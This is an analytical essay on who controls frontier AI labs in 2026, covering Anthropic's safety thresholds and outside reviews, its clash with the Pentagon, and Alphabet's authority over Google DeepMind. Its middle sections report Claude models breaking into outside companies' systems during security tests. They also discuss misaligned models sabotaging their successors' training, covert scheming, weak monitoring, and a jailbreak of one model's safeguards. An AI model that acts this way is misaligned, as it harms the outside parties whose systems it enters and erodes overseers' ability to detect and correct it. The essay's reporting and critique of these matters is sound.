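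The research threshold has the widest effects in the policy. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and the two remaining promises to delay can apply.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI by *g* each year, the doubled rate multiplies it by *g*². In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so *g* = 9 and *g*² = 81. Progress must now be both twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

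Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut *g* to 3, and AI researchers bring it back up to 9. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress without crossing the threshold, because 9 was normal before. Anthropic has a point that a steady trend is less alarming than an accelerating one. But in this example AI would be producing half of all progress, and people might already be struggling to check its work.

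The revision took effect on 8 July, one week before the date on which the August Risk Report assessed the company's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the threshold uncrossed, though with reduced confidence. Outside reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These events don't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it, but they do show why the people who want to proceed should not be the ones who define it.

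### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's most impressive case of restraint came less than ten weeks after it dropped its promise to pause alone. In April 2026 it introduced Mythos Preview, which SiliconANGLE describes as the first model able to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. Anthropic withheld it from general sale and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release.

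Nobody outside the company knows how much revenue this cost. Mowshowitz says the improvement over Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, was equal to several release cycles, so many customers would presumably have paid for it. Publicity and goodwill from the organisations that did get access may have offset some of the loss. Anthropic also avoided the damage to its business that a wave of attacks using Claude would have caused.

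The policy did not require this decision, because its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking, an omission that Mowshowitz finds odd. Anthropic's leaders chose to hold the model back. That is good evidence about their judgment but rather weak evidence about the trust, since trustees offer encouragement when management already leans their way or has not decided. If Dario Amodei turned out to have planned a general launch and changed course after hearing from the trustees, that would show that their advice has influence, but not that they could have won against a chief executive who refused.

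In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Employees use it heavily to write software and produce training data. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can stand in for its researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Withholding a model from the public prevents misuse by customers, but the lab can still use it to speed up the AI race. Anthropic's own policy also identifies heavy internal use at AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for sabotage by a misaligned model, because such a model could influence how its successors are trained.

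### METR's verdict on the risk report

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This risk is that a model with access to important systems sabotages them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the new estimate for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

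Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

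Their reason for agreeing matters more for the future than the agreement itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to scheme without leaving visible traces. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Each more capable model puts that claim in doubt, and Anthropic's business is training more capable models. The low rating would be more likely to survive the next release if it rested mainly on better safeguards.

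METR had made an earlier complaint in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

### What the people in command did not know

Two episodes from the same year suggest that good information was also lacking outside the written reports. One concerned the filters that are supposed to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert reached anyone who could have noticed the problem.

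Anthropic later had a Claude model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, so the damage may have been small. But the policy at the time allowed looser filters for trusted users only alongside access controls and monitoring. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly, and there was little or no monitoring, so Anthropic seems not to have met its own standard.

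In its February announcement ending the promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic listed these safeguards among the old policy's successes. By then, the filters had been off for tens of thousands of people for about nine months. Directors who asked whether the company was keeping its promises would probably have been told, sincerely but wrongly, that it was.

In the other episode, models broke into real companies' systems during security tests because a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which the search had missed and staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It happened in January, so when Anthropic rated the risk of misalignment "very low" in February, a Claude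 model had already broken into an outsider's system without Anthropic knowing. After the August discovery, the company widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this. The fourth incident came to light because an outside body was about to look. In September Amodei promised to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to employees', and work with them has begun. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues flatly that it is not, because METR is too small for the job, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last point is clearly correct, but the first two are harder to reconcile with METR's published verdicts, which were blunter than a captured reviewer's would be.

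METR got much deeper access for a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred, but readers have to take much of the rest on trust.

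### Slowing down together or alone

Amodei says more clearly than most chief executives that he wants the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace development at the frontier. But he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

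Anthropic was more guarded with investors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but treats the rest of pacing as a job for the whole industry. Its core business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it warns that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Companies routinely put such warnings in prospectuses because they fear shareholder lawsuits. Still, an investor who read this one would have little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down unless its rivals did too.

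In December, Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits based on perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomed the proposal, offered to work on common measures, and published Anthropic's figures for loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A lab could obey a limit on loss and still make its models far more capable through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous route. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,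 2026) notes Anthropic's further concern that labs held at a limit could use the time to invent better training methods. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so their figures are not comparable. These are good objections to using loss alone, but they would not prevent a company from setting itself a limit by some other measure.

Anthropic argues against stopping alone because the danger depends on what every developer does. If one lab stops to build safeguards, it says, the others will carry on, and those with the weakest protections will determine how fast the field moves. The careful lab will lose customers and researchers, and eventually the frontier models it needs for safety research. Less cautious developers will then build the same dangerous systems. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

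The most convincing reply uses Amodei's own concessions. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic can still pull others towards better practices when it isn't in the lead, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, as he believes, spreading them doesn't justify leading the race to more powerful AI, especially when Anthropic could spread them from second place.

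The argument against a lone pause also equates stopping temporarily with dropping out. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Yet Anthropic, not OpenAI, struggled against its rivals in the quarter that ended that month. One short pause proves little, since demand that quarter had many causes, but OpenAI did not give up the lead.

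Anthropic's argument remains strong against an open-ended pause, and its old promise had no time limit. But the argument is weak against a pause of a month or two, particularly for a company with $131 billion in cash. Every lab can also use the same argument, and if each waits for the others, none will stop, however alarming its own tests become.

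## The US government's dispute with Anthropic over limits on its models

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even if other labs did not, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, to discuss limits on the military's use of Claude. Hegseth wanted the military to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow two uses, and by the end of that week President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In June, after a separate government order, Anthropic took its two newest models offline for almost three weeks.

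A company operating under American law will probably never reach Yudkowsky's highest level of command, at which no government could undo its safety measures. But the events of 2026 show how officials can pressure a lab and what a lab can still refuse.

### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down, largely from facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive hacking. But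 they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose and strike a target by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and also that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Better models could resolve the worries about reliability. The objection about the law is political, and an elected government would understandably resent hearing it from a supplier.

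Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged draft wording for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. At the February meeting he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the military's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

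Using that act would have come closest to what Yudkowsky's highest level rules out, because the government would have removed the limits itself. Hegseth didn't carry out the threat.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, that covered every cloud company that sells to the military, and Anthropic depends on large cloud companies for computing power.

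The formal designation followed on 3 March and was based on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before, while still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day the company received the designation letter, he emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood. Amodei knew about both threats when he refused, and a refusal that puts so much revenue at risk is much better evidence of what a lab's leader believes than a speech about safety. It is less informative about the company's structure, because Amodei wrote the emails, went to the meeting and issued the refusal, and the court's account of the negotiations mentions neither Anthropic's board nor its trust.

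### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Anthropic (2026) stresses in its appeal brief that the designations under the two statutes were separate.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
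| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin's March injunction in San Francisco (Lin, 2026) also suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by ordinary lawful means. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and designated it without legal grounds. The company lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, along with some claims against agencies that had done little.

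Lin drew much of her evidence from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. Government lawyers then argued that a future version might arrive "poisoned", although the Pentagon tests each version before using it. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

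The judge also thought the government contradicted itself by calling the company a threat while considering using a law meant for essential suppliers. That point is weaker than it looks, because a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable, which would be a serious problem for an army. But it is hard to believe that Michael feared sabotage when he was days from signing a new contract.

*US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government planned to appeal. The government had already appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

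The Washington court was more deferential from the start. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the case, the judges refused in April to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges interfering with how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

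In September 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute about an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its opinions.

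Lin gives a milder account of what appear to be some of the same events. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control had been using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

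The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Washington case concerned a narrower action under a broader law. Together they let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but stop the government from banning Claude everywhere else or ordering contractors not to deal with the company. They do conflict over motive, and Lin's account fits the sequence of events better, because Hegseth could have let the contract lapse and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier.

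For other labs, the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the statute may matter more than its view of Anthropic. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its use. The majority took "deny" to mean declining to allow something, even without bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that this reading would make any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable a supply chain risk.

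She seems right about the consequence. AI companies routinely train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and this counts as denying a use in the majority's sense. The ruling lets officials exclude a lab for having such safeguards, which gives the lab a financial reason to weaken them, though it doesn't let the Pentagon remove them itself.

Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

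### What the other suppliers did

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. His January order applied to all suppliers, so any new contract with OpenAI, Google or xAI would have the same "any lawful use" wording. Google had already dropped its public pledge against weapons work in 2025.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a memo to his staff that day, which The Information later published, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was not impartial, since OpenAI was gaining a customer that Anthropic had just lost. If the safety layer consisted of filters that OpenAI ran itself, it could have been stronger in practice than Anthropic's two prohibitions, which existed only in a contract.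 Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon complied.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how AI could be misused. Backing a competitor in court against one of your employer's customers takes some courage. But a legal brief does an employer no harm, unlike the mass resignation that OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023, so it put little pressure on OpenAI or Google to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

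### Who should set the limits

The government has a better argument than those in its social media posts. Joel Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping that control after it accepts the business.

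A commander might want Claude to direct the defence of a base against hundreds of drones, too many for people to approve each shot. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit, which few commanders would accept. Voters also have no say over who runs Anthropic, whereas they can remove a president who misuses AI. A future chief executive might choose much worse limits than Amodei's.

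Anthropic could answer that a manufacturer doesn't take command of the army by refusing to sell a missile he expects to misfire. The company knows how its models fail, and it said its limits came from that knowledge. Relying on "lawful" as the only limit is also worrying, because the officials who want to use the model usually decide, at least at first, what the law allows. Courts may take years to correct them, and people under secret surveillance may never learn that they have grounds to sue.

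The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and Thayer agrees that a supplier may walk away. They mainly disagree about what the government may do to a company that refuses. Anthropic has much the better argument on this point, because barring a contractor from using Claude in its payroll department does nothing to make a weapon more reliable.

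The government's argument would be stronger if only one lab had an ability the country needed, because the military would have no alternative if that lab refused. Anthropic came close to that position with Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency had begun using the model by April, within weeks of the ban.

### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

In June the government made roughly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a powerful model with filters against misuse for hacking, alongside Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control order that the company received on 12 June, which cited national security authorities. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United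 States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

*When Washington Forced Anthropic to Pull Its Most Powerful AI Models* (Hembree, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the directive without a court order or a new law. Hembree writes for a local news site, but the claim is plausible because that department administers most controls on commercial technology. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) attributes the directive more generally to the Trump administration.

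The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all previously known. Anthropic said other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak, and that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have known of something worse than the demonstration showed. The dispute ended when the government let Anthropic restore the models, and access returned from 1 July (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

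If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic thought, customers lost two useful models for little benefit. But nobody inside the company could have stopped a model so quickly against Amodei's wishes. The government did it with one letter, whereas the trustees would have needed sympathetic directors and probably weeks. If Fable had been helping criminals break into hospitals, that speed would have been very valuable. Officials can also protect a safeguard that a company wants to remove, as state attorneys general had already shown by opposing OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control.

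As a safety measure, though, the June order was crude. It would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak but barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic from working on the fix. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so they are probably a poor way to decide whether a model is safe. A better legal power would require officials to identify the flaw, say what would fix it and justify the order to a judge soon afterwards.

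### How much command Anthropic kept

Anthropic kept control over the terms on which it would sell Claude. The Pentagon could exclude the company, and for a few weeks Trump and Hegseth threatened much of its other business, but the two limits stayed in place. This was largely because Lin suspended the government's main measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. A lab could not count on the same protection in the crisis that Yudkowsky imagines, when one decision might be irreversible. In June Anthropic complied within hours, long before any court could have heard both sides.

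The company has much less control over copies it has already delivered. Yudkowsky's "adequate" level would require its leaders to be able to erase a model on the Pentagon's systems, but they cannot. They cannot even find out what the military is using it for. If officials ignored the ban on autonomous weapons, Anthropic might learn about it from news reports.

A remote off switch would bring Anthropic closer to MIRI's standard, but it would also have made Michael's original warning true. Lin rejected that warning because the company could not interfere with a running model. The military is very unlikely to accept a system its supplier can turn off during a war, so a lab that insists on keeping command of its most dangerous models may have to refuse to hand them over.

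## Alphabet's authority over Google DeepMind

When Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they tried to keep control of its most powerful future models. Google agreed to create an ethics board as part of the deal. The London lab, which the three had founded in 2010, is now called Google DeepMind and makes Google's Gemini models. No public evidence shows that the ethics board still has any power over them.

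### The ethics board and its contract

DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board with much more power than an advisory panel. According to 9to5Google, which drew on an investigation by the magazine 1843, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It reportedly prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The board members' names were secret, though all three founders were rumoured to be among them.

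This is close to the contract that Yudkowsky's "improving" level requires. But neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders don't know who would decide whether a model counts as AGI. If Google decides, it could avoid the clause indefinitely by never calling a model AGI.

Little is known about the board's meetings. The best-documented one was in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman in good faith, but they listened to the lab's plans and then helped launch OpenAI as a rival. Members of an oversight board need to know the lab's secret plans but have no use for them, and DeepMind had apparently picked two people who could use them. Suleyman had pushed Google hardest for an ethics and safety board, but the reviewer thinks he lacked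 the political skill to get his way.

### The bid for independence

From about 2015 the founders sought legal separation from their owner, which would be stronger than a board. They reportedly called one version a "global interest company". Another would have given DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure, because they reasoned that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google rejected the request, and DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Parmy Olson relayed in techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

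Google had clear commercial reasons to keep control of DeepMind. It had paid for the lab, was covering its large losses, and wanted to earn money from the research. The founders also had little leverage, because they were asking an owner to give up control it already had. They could have threatened to resign, but Google would have kept the company. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, controlled the business before Microsoft invested, so Microsoft had to accept that structure or stay out.

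Hassabis had once hoped to manage the dangers of AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. OpenAI's founding ended that hope, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it harder to be cautious. Five months later he told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn", according to *Book review*.

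In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit and Jeff Dean its chief scientist, both reporting to Sundar Pichai, according to 21CTO's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*. The merger gave Hassabis more staff and more influence over Google's products. It probably also weakened whatever remained of the 2014 contract. Gemini came from both labs and runs on Google's own chips, so a clause protecting DeepMind's intellectual property would be hard to apply to it.

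Hassabis no longer talks like someone who wants to leave. In a note to staff in August 2026, he wrote with evident pride that the lab had "become the AI engine room of Google".

### The chain of command since August 2026

That note also announced that he was giving up day-to-day control. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president. The lab no longer has its own chief executive.

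| Person or body | Power over the lab | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Runs the lab and oversees Gemini's development | Pichai |
| Demis Hassabis | Advises Kavukcuoglu and Pichai | Pichai |
| Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet | Can overrule both | Alphabet's board |
| Alphabet's board | Can overrule or dismiss Pichai | Shareholders |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Can elect the whole board if they vote together | Nobody |

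The change may have been smaller than it looked. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Hassabis's note supports this, since he wrote that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and other leaders "for a while". *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer who said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. If so, people who were reassured in 2025 to have a safety-minded scientist in charge of Gemini were already partly mistaken.

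*Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Google is concentrating its AI leadership at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google denies that power is shifting away from London. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, but Pichai can grant or withdraw that autonomy.

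### How two people outvote everyone else

Page and Brin, who founded Google, controlled 52.7% of Alphabet's votes at its annual meeting on 5 June 2026. Their power comes from Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share. All insiders together held 58.9% of the votes with 6.9% of the shares.

The founders' own stake is smaller still, at about 6% of the company. Their 52.7% of Alphabet's 14.18 billion votes comes to about 7.47 billion, or roughly 747 million Class B shares at ten votes each. If every other share had one vote, they would need just over 9% of the company for a majority, but close to half of Alphabet's shares have no vote.

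Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 52% of Alphabet's votes with roughly 11% of its stock, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an undated shareholder proposal on the investor site PRI. Their ownership has since fallen by nearly half, but their control has not weakened.

Unlike Anthropic's founders, Page and Brin could lose their majority by selling shares. Class B shares become ordinary one-vote shares when an outsider buys them, so the two would drop below 50% of the votes if they sold about 70 million, less than a tenth of their holding. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about whether to replace Pichai, the other shareholders would decide.

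Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require directors to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Alphabet (2026) named ten candidates in its proxy statement, including Page, Brin and Pichai, and all ten won. All ten shareholder proposals failed, including one, listed by Boardroom Alpha, on the board's oversight of AI. Another proposal, for one vote per share, received 31% of the vote overall but an estimated 96% from shareholders outside the insider group.

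No one outside this chain can dismiss Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, elect a director against the founders' wishes, or order the lab to delay a model. Outside investors cannot do so even if nearly all of them agree, and neither can the staff or any body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Governments can intervene through the law, as they can at any company. Alphabet's directors also have less freedom to put safety ahead of profit, because the company is not a public benefit corporation.

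The founders' views therefore matter a good deal, and Yudkowsky chose Page as his example of someone who fails even the lowest level of command. Brin came out of retirement to work on Google's AI, and employees described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". This involvement gives him practical influence over Gemini in addition to his votes, but it doesn't show what he would do about a dangerous model.

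### Who approves a release

Google DeepMind first published its safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. Its *Frontier safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest. The framework covers four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control.

If a Gemini model might help a small group make a biological weapon, staff run "early warning evaluations" before its first release outside Google. These measure how close the model is to a Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model without safeguards could make severe harm more likely. An alert threshold set somewhat lower is meant to give staff time to prepare. If the model reaches the critical level, they add safeguards such as monitoring and identity checks, test whether attackers can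 get around them, and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the release can then go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. This is a real approval step, but the document never identifies that function. Its one-paragraph governance section says that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated" but does not name a person or committee.

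The February 2025 version named three bodies that could review plans for dangerous models: the lab's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. All three were internal, but an employee could at least have known where to take an objection. Version 3.1 mentions "escalation procedures" but doesn't describe them. Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026), but there is no public sign that it approves models.

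The rules leave Google a lot of discretion in other ways too.

- Google may count a release as adding little risk if another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker protections. Anthropic's board and trust must approve heavy reliance on this argument, but at Google the same unnamed function decides.
- Small releases, for instance to a few trusted testers, can skip the full assessment if that function considers the risk acceptable.
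- Safeguards against misuse apply only to models released outside the company. Models that could accelerate AI research also need approval for high-risk internal uses, but Google can keep developing them as long as it judges their security adequate.
- Security levels are recommendations. For a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost, Google recommends very strong protection against theft, but adds that the whole field must adopt it.

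The last point has the same weakness as Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally, and acting on it could leave the models most worth stealing poorly guarded everywhere.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, welcomes the framework's stricter security standard and its new lower thresholds, which catch models that could do significant but not severe harm. But it calls the governance section "thin" and objects that the framework relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Both criticisms seem right, and the second is more serious. California's SB 53 makes the framework binding, but the framework is hard to violate because Google satisfies it whenever its own unnamed officials find a risk acceptable.

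### Moving the people who assess the risks

The approval depends on the quality of the risk assessment behind it, and in September 2026 Google moved many of the assessors out of Google DeepMind. About 90 people on the AI responsibility team went to the global affairs division, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian site iXBT, reports that they assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

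The move could in principle make the team more independent. An assessor who no longer works for the executive in charge of Gemini has less to fear from telling him that it isn't ready. But the team's new division handles Google's lobbying and public policy, and its president, Kent Walker, has his own reasons to prefer reassuring findings. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that the team might lose access to unfinished models. This is probably the most practical worry, because assessors need to use a model to assess it.

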